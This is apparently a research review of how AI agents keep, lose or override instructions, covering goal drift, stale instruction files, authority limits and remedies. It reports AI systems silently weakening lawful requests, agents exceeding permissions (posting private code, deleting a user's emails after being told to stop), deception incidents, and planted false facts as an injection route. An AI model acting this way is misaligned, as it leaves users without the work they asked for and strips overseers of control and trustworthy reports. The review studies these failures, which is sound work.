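When they started from scratch, all the models except GPT-4o-mini showed little or no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had the model continue it for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, generally further than before. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but often failed to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. This second test used a single GPT-4o-mini run, so a different history might have been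 easier or harder to resist.

In another version, the system prompt itself told agents to minimise emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then return to pursuing profit. Most models that took over from GPT-4o-mini in the 32-step version recognised the new goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks GPT-4o-mini had already bought.

Menon and colleagues also replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal after 15 steps, without announcing the change. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The profit instruction was no longer in the context, so these models were disobeying the only goal in their instructions because their own earlier actions had pursued profit. Judged by the trades alone, this would look like over-adherence to the first instruction. The GPT and Gemini models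 switched at once, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning in most cases.

A model's obedience to the instruction hierarchy poorly predicted how well it resisted drift. The researchers tested obedience by putting the profit goal in the system prompt and then having the user ask for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the system prompt, and they also resisted drift well. Qwen3-235B was the next most obedient, but it picked up drift easily. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did what the user asked, yet they resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B in some of the other tests. Eight models are too few to estimate the relationship precisely, but a weak one makes sense because a list of past trades contains no command for the hierarchy to rank.

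### When the model substitutes its own judgment

Models also depart from instructions that nothing in the context contradicts. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting agreed payment terms or writing an HR policy. It counted a response as a silent override if the model weakened or changed the request without saying so.

Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 42.8% of the requests and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. The next highest rates were 13.8% for Gemini 4 Neon and 12.4% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Excluding requests without a complete result raises the Claude rates to 46.3% for Opus and 35.8% for Fable. The two Claude models overrode legal requests most often (70.8%), but the other models' rate was also fairly high there (19.9%). On HR requests, the rates were 66.7% for the two Claude models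 and 5.1% for the others.

AlShikh then challenged Claude about 65 of the overrides over four turns. In 75.4% of these cases, Claude admitted that it had substituted its own judgment. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model may agree that it did something wrong just because the user keeps insisting that it did.

This silence contrasts with Claude Code's behavior on stale instruction files, where it nearly always reported the conflict and then usually obeyed. Claude Code was running a different Claude model, but the kind of request probably matters too. A model has little reason to object to a line about `print`, but a harsh contract or HR policy could hurt someone, and models are trained to avoid causing harm.

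Instructions also conflict with training in older and smaller models. In examples from *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), GPT-4o was told to report only what a document said, but it wrote summaries that stated the opposite without warning the reader. The paper attributes this to priorities from alignment training. Trained habits may override instructions even when no values are involved, since *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) found that small models failed to follow instructions that departed from the usual aim of a familiar task.

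Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than other recent ones to act outside the boundaries it is given. This may be true despite AlShikh's result, because a model that softens a payment clause in a draft has disobeyed the user but hasn't used any file or account without permission.

### Agents that exceed their authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that go beyond what the user has permitted. They developed 286 tasks from 44 real cases. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, although the user never gave it permission to post.

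The agents could complete every task within the user's limits, and the software never blocked the forbidden action. Four models, each in three harnesses and at two levels of reasoning effort, exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. The researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary work. They also counted only the forbidden actions they had specified for each task, so they may have missed others.

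In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary, harmless pressure (23.5% of runs) than under a prompt injection attack (17.6%). This may be because training against injections teaches models to distrust planted commands but not to resist a tempting step that nobody commanded.

More reasoning made no overall difference to how often agents overstepped (19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high), although it had helped a lot against contrary examples. Perhaps reasoning helps a model recall a clear instruction but not work out where a loosely worded permission ends. Agents that asked the user something before finishing the task overstepped less often (14.0% against 21.6%), but they chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused the whole difference.

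An agent can exceed the limits on its authority by following its other instructions too rigidly. In one task, the user wanted a quarterly target figure from the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored the limit on where to look and searched outside the workspace for the figure. It read a private finance file and kept searching until it ran out of steps.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had a similar problem with the open-source agent OpenClaw in February 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post that quotes her account, reports that she asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, the agent began deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer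 to end it.

This probably happened because the harness had compressed the conversation to make room for all the email and lost Yue's condition. Afterwards Yue asked whether the agent remembered the rule, and it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". That doesn't show that the agent had the rule in its context while it was deleting, because her question had just restated the rule. Compression doesn't explain why the agent ignored her order to stop, unless that message reached it too late.

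There are other cases like Yue's. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved deception as well as overreach. The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is, because it doesn't count the jobs that went well.

### What decides which failure appears?

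At least five things could determine whether an agent keeps or loses an instruction: how far the instruction is from the current step, whether it survives compression, how specific it is, whether it conflicts with the model's trained preferences, and how often the context repeats or contradicts it.

The effect of distance from the instruction is hard to separate from the other causes. In Camassa and Shiller's test, more contrary replies also put more text between the instruction and the final question. Xiang avoided this problem, but only in small models. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) mentions a claim that agents' compliance collapses between the 5th and 20th turns, but notes that it comes from an illustrative example in a blog.

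The evidence on trained preferences is more direct but uneven. On average, Camassa and Shiller's 13 models followed the instruction to say "I love being helpful" in 32% of trials and the instruction to say "I hate being helpful" in 18%. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions that fitted its values or the facts in 87% of trials, and those that conflicted with them in 6%. Llama 3.3 70B followed both kinds at nearly the same rate. With varied replies, the average gap shrank to 4 percentage points, and Kimi K2 followed the instruction to express a dislike of being helpful far more often than the instruction to express a liking for it.

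Menon and colleagues partly tested specificity by explicitly telling the agent to use its whole budget, including stocks it already held. GPT-5-mini then followed the goal consistently, which it hadn't done before, but the change made little difference for the other models. *MultiVerse* (2026) found that agents most often broke instructions about the content and format of replies, when to ask for clarification, and which procedures to follow. So adherence also depends on the kind of instruction, though these categories don't measure how specific an instruction is.

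These factors can make an agent lose one instruction and keep following another that is outdated, all within one session. Suppose a developer starts a session by telling a coding agent, "Tidy up the old exports, but check with me before you delete anything." The project's CLAUDE.md still says "Use print() for progress messages", although the team has moved to logging. After several hours, the harness replaces the older messages with a summary that mentions the tidying but not the need to check before deleting, while it keeps CLAUDE.md in full. The agent then deletes some exports without asking and writes a new script that uses print, just as the agents in Xu and Wu's projects usually followed the stale file.

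| Factor | Tested? | "Check with me before you delete anything" | "Use print() for progress messages" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distance** | Yes, but often mixed with other factors | Far back, at the start of the session | Equally far back, so distance alone can't explain the difference |
| **Compression** | No, only Yue's case suggests it | Missing from the summary | Still in the context, word for word |
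| **Specificity** | Partly | Leaves open whether overwriting a file counts as deleting it | Names the exact function |
| **Trained preferences** | Yes, with uneven results | May conflict with a trained habit of finishing the job | Conflicts with little, if anything |
| **Repetition** | Yes for contrary examples, but not for restating a rule | Each deletion without approval becomes a contrary example | Each new print call becomes an example to copy |

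An experiment could swap the two instructions, putting the approval rule in CLAUDE.md and the print convention in the chat. If compression is the main cause, the agent should now ask before deleting files and forget the print convention. If it still deletes files without asking, the conflict with its trained habits is a more likely explanation.

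## When should an agent depart from its instructions?

An agent that deletes exports without asking but keeps writing `print` should instead have followed the approval rule and questioned the instruction to use `print`. An outside observer can see this easily, but the agent has to decide from its context alone, where an outdated instruction can look much like a current one.

When an instruction conflicts with what an agent finds, a good policy in most cases is for the agent to correct the instruction's facts but keep to its limits. If a test folder has moved, the agent can run the tests in the new place and mention the change. If the tests have become slow and seem pointless, it still needs permission to skip them. People disagree about how much an agent should correct on its own.

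### The case for holding firm

An operator, meaning the business that deploys an agent, usually tests a system prompt before release and expects the same behaviour afterwards. If the agent may set an instruction aside whenever circumstances seem to have changed, the operator can't learn much from those tests. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and priorities Anthropic wants its models to have. It favours judgement over rules, but grants that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate.

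However, firm instructions do not guarantee control over an agent's behaviour. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 research papers and found contradictory claims about what system-level instructions can achieve. They warn that policymakers who regulate the text of a prompt may get a "false sense of control" over the resulting behaviour. An operator might answer that unreliable obedience is a reason to make agents more reliable, not to give them more grounds for departing from instructions.

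Responsibility is also clearer when an agent follows its instructions. If an outdated instruction leads to bad code, the team can find the instruction it wrote and fix it, but nobody has written down the decision that went wrong if the agent acted on its own interpretation of what the team wanted. The team may also have had reasons for the instruction that the agent can't see. Anthropic wants Claude to put its specific guidelines ahead of more general helpfulness partly because they often reflect knowledge that Claude lacks.

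But authors can only answer for what they know. A team can't correct an instruction if no agent reports the problem, and Codex CLI almost never reported stale files. The argument from responsibility therefore supports telling the author about a problem at least as strongly as it supports obeying.

Security is the best reason for an agent to stick to its instructions. If an agent drops an instruction whenever it reads something suggesting that the instruction is out of date, an attacker can plant a false fact instead of a command, such as a note in a shared folder that the approval step ended last week. Training a model to ignore commands in tool output may not help much, because the note contains no command. Anthropic also warns that agents have had little exposure to people who want to exploit them, and have few defences against such people.

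One reply is to let evidence such as the note justify stopping to ask, but not going ahead without approval. An attacker could still waste people's time with false alarms, but that usually does far less harm than an unapproved deletion. The agent can also give more weight to what it has checked itself. If it runs the old test command and finds no tests, an attacker would have had to tamper with the project itself to mislead it.

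A commenter in *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong discussion, makes a longer-term argument for plain obedience. If developers try to give a model complicated goals, its failure to cooperate is no longer a clear warning, because it might be acting on those goals as intended. This argument is about the values trained into a model, so it applies less to an agent that corrects a folder name. Requiring agents to report every departure would preserve some of the warning, but those reports would miss the silent overrides that AlShikh found.

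### The case for interpretation

People who write instructions can't foresee everything. Anthropic gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which leaves out the size, the budget and how soon the buyer needs them. OpenAI describes a user who tells an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. Both users care about more than the literal result, and any sensible assistant should know that.

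The problem gets worse over time, because an author writes an instruction once and agents may apply it for months. Whoever wrote "Use print() for progress messages" presumably wanted the program's messages to be consistent. Now that the program uses logging, an agent that follows the instruction makes them inconsistent.

An agent that follows instructions strictly still has to interpret them. OpenAI notes that a user may forget the word "not" or misremember something. An agent told to check before deleting has to decide whether overwriting a file counts as deleting. Even an agent that always obeys the latest message has to judge whether that message changes the subject or continues it.

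An agent can guess wrong about someone's purpose, and it may not be good at judging its own guess. In the shared-backend experiment, some agents decided that a performance test was a fair way to choose a language, though no user had asked for a test. An employee who second-guesses a manager usually knows the manager and can ask a colleague, while an agent may have only one file, by an author it knows nothing about. Copies of the same model also tend to behave alike, so one bad interpretation can recur across many sessions.

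These objections apply more to acting on a guess than to making one. An agent can work out what the author probably wanted and then ask the author to confirm it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In the *Model Spec* of 27 October 2025, OpenAI says that a later message can supersede an earlier one of the same rank without contradicting it, for instance "by changing the context of the request". Under this guidance, a model that can't tell whether the user has changed the subject should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still applies, while considering cues such as the time between messages.

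These rules are a better fit for a user who changes their mind than for the print case. In the print case, the agent would have to rely on the separate provision for instructions it suspects are mistaken. OpenAI also asks models to consider the "underlying intent and context" of an instruction, which supports using the code as evidence.

This is less certain because, under another rule in the same document, models should not let lower-ranking content influence how they interpret higher-level principles. OpenAI's examples are manipulative, such as a claim that thousands of people will die unless the model complies, so the rule probably doesn't apply to honest facts in a codebase. But an agent can't always tell an honest fact from a manipulative claim.

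OpenAI is much stricter about what a model may do than about how it interprets an instruction. The user and the model should share an understanding of the scope of the model's actions, including acceptable costs and when it must stop for approval. The model may not go outside that scope without permission, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. For example, it can advise a user on a difficult situation with a colleague, but it must not message the colleague on its own initiative.

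OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says models should use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with an earlier one and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

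In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that a model that follows instructions "only literally" fails in cases people did not fully anticipate, but a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI's solution is for the model to raise what the person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can suggest that they might regret it, but it shouldn't act as if they had already decided not to send it. The same approach applies to instructions from developers.

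This advice is sensible when someone is there to answer. It is less helpful to an agent working overnight, which has to do something about the print line before anyone can respond. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In its constitution for Claude, which Lawfare dates to 21 January 2026, the company generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does set. It wants Claude to find the best action in situations that rules "might fail to anticipate". If an operator did not anticipate a situation when writing an instruction, Claude should consider what the operator would most plausibly want.

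Mowshowitz thinks the October update widened the contrast between the two companies, with OpenAI emphasising rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character. But both approaches would probably lead an agent to respond to an outdated line in an instruction file in much the same way, by considering what the team wanted and pointing out the conflict. Both companies' documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match its document, and in the tests of stale files, agents from both companies sometimes fell far short of handling outdated lines well.

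### Four ways to respond

An agent that finds an apparent conflict between an instruction and the facts can comply, comply and report the conflict, pause and ask, or depart and report it. Departing silently is not a good option, because whoever wrote the instruction can't correct a mistake they don't know about.

| Response | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | The evidence of a change is weak, or the author wanted the instruction to hold under this kind of pressure | The mathematics tutor keeps giving hints after the pupil demands the solution |
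| **Comply and report** | The author may have a reason the agent can't see, and following the instruction does little harm | The agent writes print because the team may be moving back to it, and says that the other modules use logging |
| **Pause and ask** | A mistake would be costly or hard to undo, and someone can answer | The agent asks before it pays a supplier into a new bank account |
| **Depart and report** | The agent has checked that the instruction is wrong, and the alternative is within its permissions and easy to undo | The agent runs pyflow's tests in their new folder and says that the old command finds none |

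An agent can check for itself whether a description in its instructions, such as the location of the tests, is accurate. But only a rule's author, or someone else with the authority to change it, can lift a rule. If a rule seems to have become inconvenient, the agent should ask whether it can be lifted and keep following it in the meantime.

The strength of the evidence depends partly on who could have produced it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells an assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but attackers have added steps that turn off two-factor authentication (a second check at login) and give outsiders administrative access. OpenAI wants the assistant to stop and ask whether the user really means those steps, even though the instruction literally covers them, because they contradict ordinary security practice.

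An uncertain agent can still make progress by taking reversible actions. OpenAI tells models to prefer steps they can easily undo, and to consider a backup or a trial run before any step they can't. If a user asks an agent to get rid of old promotional emails, OpenAI recommends offering to archive them instead, which still clears them away but lets the user recover any that matter.

If nobody is available to answer a question, pausing can hold up an entire job. The agent can usually finish the parts that don't depend on the answer, choose the more reversible option for the rest, and put the question at the top of its report. If every option for a step is hard to reverse, the agent should normally leave that step undone. Asking too often is a problem even when someone is available. OpenAI warns that people who face constant requests for confirmation may start approving them automatically.

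### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a company uses an instruction file to tell its payments agent to pay a supplier, Harbour, into the account ending 4417. This month the agent finds an email, apparently from Harbour, with a new account number. The agent can pay the old account, pay the new one, or ask someone to phone Harbour. The figures below are invented.

If the change is real and the agent pays the old account, the payment bounces, and the late fee and extra work cost $300. If the change isn't real and the agent pays the new account, an honest mistake, such as an email meant for another customer, costs $500 to sort out, while a fraudster's email costs the full $10,000 payment. Asking costs $40 in staff time, whatever the answer.

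Let *p* be the probability that the change is real and *q* the probability that a fraudster planted the email. Assume a 5% chance of an honest mistake, so *p* = 0.95 − *q*. The expected costs are:

- comply: 300 × *p*
- depart: (500 × 0.05) + (10,000 × *q*) = 25 + 10,000*q*
- ask: 40

If fraud is impossible, departing costs $25 on average and is the best choice. With a 2% chance of fraud, the agent is still 93% sure that the change is real (*p* falls only from 0.95 to 0.93), but the expected cost of departing rises to $225, so asking is better. Asking becomes cheaper than departing as soon as *q* exceeds 0.15%, so the agent only has to recognise that fraud is a realistic possibility and doesn't need an accurate estimate of *q*.

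| Situation | Comply | Depart | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No chance of fraud** | $285 | $25 | $40 | Depart |
| **2% chance of fraud** | $279 | $225 | $40 | Ask |
| **2% chance of fraud, but the company can recover the payment for $500** | $279 | $35 | $40 | Depart |
| **2% chance of fraud, and a slow answer raises the cost of asking to $260** | $279 | $225 | $260 | Depart |

The third row shows why it matters whether an action can be undone. If the company can get the money back cheaply, the agent can act on the email and report what it did, which gives someone a chance to notice the fraud in time to recover the money.

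The last row is less convincing than it looks because it assumes that the chance of fraud is fixed. If fraudsters learn that the agent pays new accounts whenever nobody can answer quickly, they will send more of these emails. At a 4% chance of fraud, departing costs $425, complying costs $273 and asking is cheapest again at $260. An operator therefore has to consider how attackers will react to a policy, which is a reason for an agent not to depart from its instructions whenever outsiders can write to the sources it reads.

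The calculation also assumes that whoever answers checks the payment. If that person approves half of the wrong payments without looking, the expected cost of asking at a 2% chance of fraud rises to $40 + (0.5 × $225) = $152.50. If they approve everything, it rises to $265, which is worse than departing, because the company pays for the delay and gets no protection from it.

Reporting barely affects the cost of a single payment, but it can reduce the cost of later ones. If the change is real and the agent keeps paying the old account without telling anyone, the company loses $300 every month until someone notices.

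### Where the positions still disagree

Whether agents should treat safety rules differently from ordinary conventions is unsettled. Those who favour interpretation can argue that an agent should follow both by asking what the author would want now. Those who favour firmness can reply that people write safety rules for the moments when breaking them seems reasonable, so an agent's confidence that a rule no longer applies shouldn't count for much.

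In a hypothetical case, an agent is told, "Get Priya's approval before you restart the production database", but Priya has since left the company. If the agent follows the instruction literally, it can never restart the database, and if it ignores the instruction entirely, it might restart the database without anyone's approval. Priya's departure changes who can approve the restart, but the requirement for approval should still apply. The best response is therefore to find out who has taken over her job and wait for that person's answer.

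An agent often can't tell whether an instruction is a preference or a safety rule, because most directives in instruction files come without a reason. "Don't edit config.yaml" could be a matter of tidiness, or it could be the only thing protecting a live service. The instruction hierarchy doesn't help, since every line in one file has the same rank. Treating every unexplained prohibition as a safety rule is the cautious choice, but it means the agent asks more questions. People who write instruction files could avoid many of those questions by adding a few words about why each prohibition exists.

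People also disagree about who should decide. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, points out that an agent with a legitimate goal can still devise workarounds that exceed the authority it had for the original task. Soto wants the surrounding system to reauthorise the agent whenever the task materially changes, so that the agent doesn't extend its own authority in order to finish. This would work well for payments, where a program can easily detect a new account number. It would be much harder for coding conventions, because the system would have to judge whether an old convention still fits the code, which is the same judgement the agent finds difficult.

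Greater capability doesn't clearly favour either position. A more capable model should be better at working out what an instruction's author wanted, which is partly why OpenAI asks its models to go beyond their specific instructions. It may also act on a mistaken interpretation faster and defend it more persuasively. Researchers could make progress by measuring how often agents' departures match what the authors would have wanted, with both honest and planted evidence. If agents did well with honest evidence but poorly with planted evidence, they should be free to act on facts they can verify themselves, and should ask before acting on anything an outsider could have written.

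## What makes agents adapt better, and at what cost?

Several remedies make agents adapt much better, and some require almost no extra resources. The main doubt is whether these remedies also make agents easier to mislead. In most of the tests, the newer information was always true, so an agent could have scored well by believing whatever it read last.

Four remedies mentioned earlier helped a good deal: Xu and Wu's sentence giving existing code priority, Ye's short switching policy, the training on altered environments that Singh and colleagues tested, and stating a user's changed preference, which raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 27% to about 49%.

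### Learning what a policy was meant to say

An agent can follow a written policy perfectly and still do something the organisation did not want. In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) treat the written policy as an imperfect statement of what the organisation wants. Before release, their agent uses a developer's feedback to refine its interpretation of the policy.

In their main example, an airline's policy offers $50 per passenger to a customer who "complains about delayed flights and wants to change or cancel". Suppose a Silver member reports that a flight for her party of three was late, but wants to keep the booking. An agent that reasons correctly from the written rule will give her nothing. But the rule is badly written. The airline means to compensate any eligible customer for a confirmed delay, so she should get 3 × $50 = $150.

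With PolicyBank, a developer marks this conversation as a failure and explains that the agent should have offered compensation whether or not the customer wanted to change the booking. A second model then reviews the record and can add an entry to the agent's memory, revise an existing one or leave the memory unchanged. Each entry covers one use of one tool, including when it applies and who is eligible. Here, the revised entry would drop the condition about changing the booking and require a confirmed delay and either travel insurance or Silver or Gold membership. The agent looks up these entries during later conversations.

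The researchers tested the agent on new versions of the tasks it had failed, such as the same problem with a different customer. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results for the airline.

| What the agent learned from | Success on one attempt | Success on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **The written policy alone** | 1% | 0% |
| **Pass or fail marks** | 31% | 0% |
| **Marks with an explanation** | 74% | 48% |
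| **A clarification written by a person** | 90% | 87% |

The explanation matters, since marks alone never produced reliable behaviour. But a developer who can explain the right behaviour could often correct the policy instead, and the human-written clarification did better. Choi and colleagues reply that editing the text is easy, but finding which clause is wrong is hard as the policy grows.

The test is narrow. Its 30 new tasks are based on only four policy flaws, and each comes right after the task it was based on. The "true" requirements came from an existing benchmark, from answer labels that contradicted its written policy. Elsewhere, people have corrected such labels as mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn unwritten expectations from feedback, but not that it can tell whether the policy or the feedback is right.

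Learning also made the agent override the policy when it shouldn't have. The airline's insurance covered cancellations for health or weather reasons. Feedback led the agent to accept other reasons too, and it then approved a voluntary cancellation that didn't qualify. Further feedback taught it to separate unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. A mistake like this is harmless in testing, but after release it could cost money until someone noticed. Choi and colleagues leave hostile feedback to future work. They expect the method to handle new regulations, but they tested it on policies that were flawed from the start and did not change.

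### Predicting a result and then checking it

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied agents in text-based simulations of homes and science labs. In one example, an agent sees a knife on a countertop but reasons that it still needs to find one and keeps searching. They call this failure to update "belief inertia".

To measure it, they stopped the agent and put a yes-or-no question to the model, such as whether a key was in a box. They compared how strongly it leaned towards "yes" with and without the record of the job so far:

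belief score = truth × (lean towards "yes" with the record − lean towards "yes" without it)

Truth is +1 if the right answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". Subtracting the second lean removes any general preference for one answer. For example, if the right answer is "yes" and the two leans are −1 and +1, the score is −2, meaning the record pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

In 100 cases where agents had overlooked something, the average score was near zero before the agent acted. It became clearly negative after the agent acted but before it saw the result, and stayed negative after the result arrived. The agents seem to have formed a wrong expectation when they acted and then kept it. When the researchers added a true description of the surroundings, the agents' beliefs became correct and the agents succeeded more often.

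The remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, makes the agent do this correction itself. After each action, the agent writes what it expected, compares that with what happened, and revises a short description of the world, which replaces the full history in its context. Success rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points when the method was only part of the prompt, and by 10.4 points when the researchers trained models to use it.

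The method also saved computation, because the description is shorter than the history. In one comparison, it cut the average number of tokens per task from about 1,213 to 893. But Wan and colleagues found that small agents often do better with a shorter history, so the shorter input may explain part of the performance gain. The method still outperformed a version that wrote the description directly, which suggests that predicting and checking also help. However, the prediction isn't a true forecast, because in the method's formal definition the model already has the new observation in its input when it writes what it expected, so it could adjust the expectation to fit.

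When an agent replaces its history with a description, it can lose any condition that the description leaves out. Compression probably caused an agent to lose a condition this way in Summer Yue's inbox. Wang and colleagues also warn that sparse or noisy observations could make the agent's beliefs unstable.

### Training a model to reconsider its earlier reasoning

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a user adds or corrects information over several messages. They call a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning in these conversations "contextual inertia."

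GPT-4o rated how closely the reasoning in a model's final answer resembled the reply before it, using the labels weak, moderate and strong. Most ratings were strong, and their distribution was similar for right and wrong final answers. Models therefore seemed to carry over bad reasoning about as readily as good reasoning. However, the scale is crude, and two replies about the same problem will usually look alike. A second, more informative analysis used problems that a model could usually solve when it received all the information at once. GPT-4o traced 70 to 90% of the wrong final answers to the model's earlier replies rather than to a new mistake at the end.

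The training method uses the model's ability to solve the problem in one message as a guide, or anchor. The model writes several final answers to a conversation that has gone badly, and each answer earns a reward:

reward = correctness + anchor score ÷ number of answers

Correctness is 1 or 0. The anchor score measures how likely the original model would be to write the same answer if it received all the correct information in one message. It is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would score √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

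The table shows accuracy on maths problems in which the user first gave wrong values and then corrected them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 60.3% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 66.9% | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| **Qwen3-4B** | 81.4% | 88.2% | 89.8% |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | 58.5% | 62.0% | 64.0% |

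Most of the improvement on corrections came from training on such conversations, and the anchor added at most two points. The anchor helped more when the user supplied the facts piece by piece. On maths problems presented this way, Qwen2.5-3B scored 63.6% after ordinary training and 71.5% with the anchor.

After the training, the models' final answers still resembled their previous replies when the conversation had gone well, but less so when it had gone wrong. This suggests that the models became more selective about reusing their earlier work and did not simply discard it. The training also had small drawbacks. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on maths problems given in a single message fell from 78.2% to 75.4%, and it used about 17% more tokens in maths conversations.

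However, the user's corrections were always true, so a model could have learned simply to trust the user's latest figure. Chen and colleagues report no test with false corrections. Such a test would show whether the model had learned to reconsider or to defer to the user.

### Fetching the current policy during the job

An agent that fetches a policy just before acting should at least avoid working from an old copy. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested simulated support agents that could request their company's policy through a tool. All four authors work for Skilder, whose product was part of the comparison.

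For a service outage, the policy required the agent to open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension, and offer a 50% credit if the customer declined. The agent could give a refund only after the customer turned down both offers. In one scenario, agents fetched the policy in all 90 trials but recorded the required credit offer in only 54, so having the current text in context doesn't ensure that an agent follows it.

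The experiment doesn't measure the benefit of fetching the policy late, because every version of the agent fetched it in the same way and the policy never changed. To measure that benefit, researchers could give some agents the policy at the start, change it during the job, and have other agents fetch the new version. Fetching helps only if someone keeps the stored policy up to date.

Fetching a policy also creates a security problem. The policy arrives as tool output, which normally has no authority, so the agent's instructions must tell it to obey that source. Anyone who can edit the source can then give the agent orders.

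### Checks outside the model

A separate program can block an action regardless of what the agent has concluded. Stettler and colleagues added one that blocked refunds until the agent had completed the earlier steps. For agents with every tool available from the start, trials with a premature refund fell from 9 of 30 to none, and fully successful trials rose from 20 to 27.

With the company's own product, the same rule reduced the number of trials with premature refunds from 5 to none, but fully successful trials fell from 25 to 24. The program blocked agents in 12 of those trials. The blocked agents still had to work out the right action, and only 8 completed a valid refund.

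*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns each customer-service policy into a flow chart. Before the agent answers a customer, a second model finds the first unfinished step and prompts the agent to do it. With GPT-5.4, the share of tasks that succeeded on all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%, averaged across airline, retail and telecom tasks. It rose from 19% to 61% in telecom, where nearly all of the policy consists of procedures, and barely changed in retail.

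Their earlier system, *PolicyGuard* (2026), checks an agent only when it tries to change data, by which point the agent may already have skipped a step. It reached 20% on the telecom tasks. On a smaller set of retail tasks, putting the flow chart in the agent's own prompt lowered success from 58% to 35%, while the full system, which uses a second model, reached 73%.

The second model costs about $0.40 per conversation. The system blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message, but an agent that ignores the advice and immediately tries again can still make the change.

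An outside check can make over-adherence worse when the policy is wrong. If the airline's flow chart included the faulty compensation rule, the second model would help the agent refuse customers more consistently. Choi and colleagues make the same criticism of systems of this kind. Kang and colleagues prepared one flow chart per policy and never changed it, so their results don't show how well the system would handle a new rule.

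### Reviewing instruction files

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving every rule an owner, a reason, a trigger for review and a condition for deleting it. But no trial seems to have measured whether review dates reduce the number of outdated rules.

Scheduled reviews may catch outdated instructions too late. Xu and Wu describe an instruction file in the Codex CLI repository that, for 24 days, included an instruction to update a document that no longer existed. A quarterly review would probably have missed it. Reviewers also need to check the content, since an outdated line can remain after many edits to the rest of the file.

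A review triggered by the change itself would be better. For example, when a developer moves a folder, a script could search the instruction files for the folder's old location. The checker that Treude and Baltes used does something similar for names in the code, but it can raise false alarms. It also can't check whether a convention like "Use print() for progress messages" still applies.

Agents could report those cases so that a team can correct the file. With Xu and Wu's sentence in place, both coding agents listed the conflicts they found. A team with little time could start with the commands that most tasks need, such as the test command, as Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest. Letting agents edit the file themselves would be faster but riskier, because text planted in one session could become an instruction in every later one.

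### Do the remedies make agents easier to mislead?

A method that makes agents trust recent information could reduce over-adherence but also make them more vulnerable to prompt injection or more likely to override instructions they should still follow. Few of the studies checked for these side effects.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Tests with false or planted information | Evidence on unwanted departures |
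|---|---|---|---|
| **Refining a policy from feedback** | Airline success from 1% to 74% | None reported | One wrong approval, later corrected |
| **Predicting, checking and revising** | 3.3 points by prompting, 10.4 by training | None reported | None reported |
| **Training with single-turn anchors** | Qwen2.5-7B from 66.9% to 82.2% on corrected problems | None reported | Good earlier reasoning mostly kept |
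| **A second model with a flow chart** | Success on all four attempts from 42% to 62% | Successful attacks by lying users fell from 20.0% to 8.7% | Forbidden requests handled at least as well |
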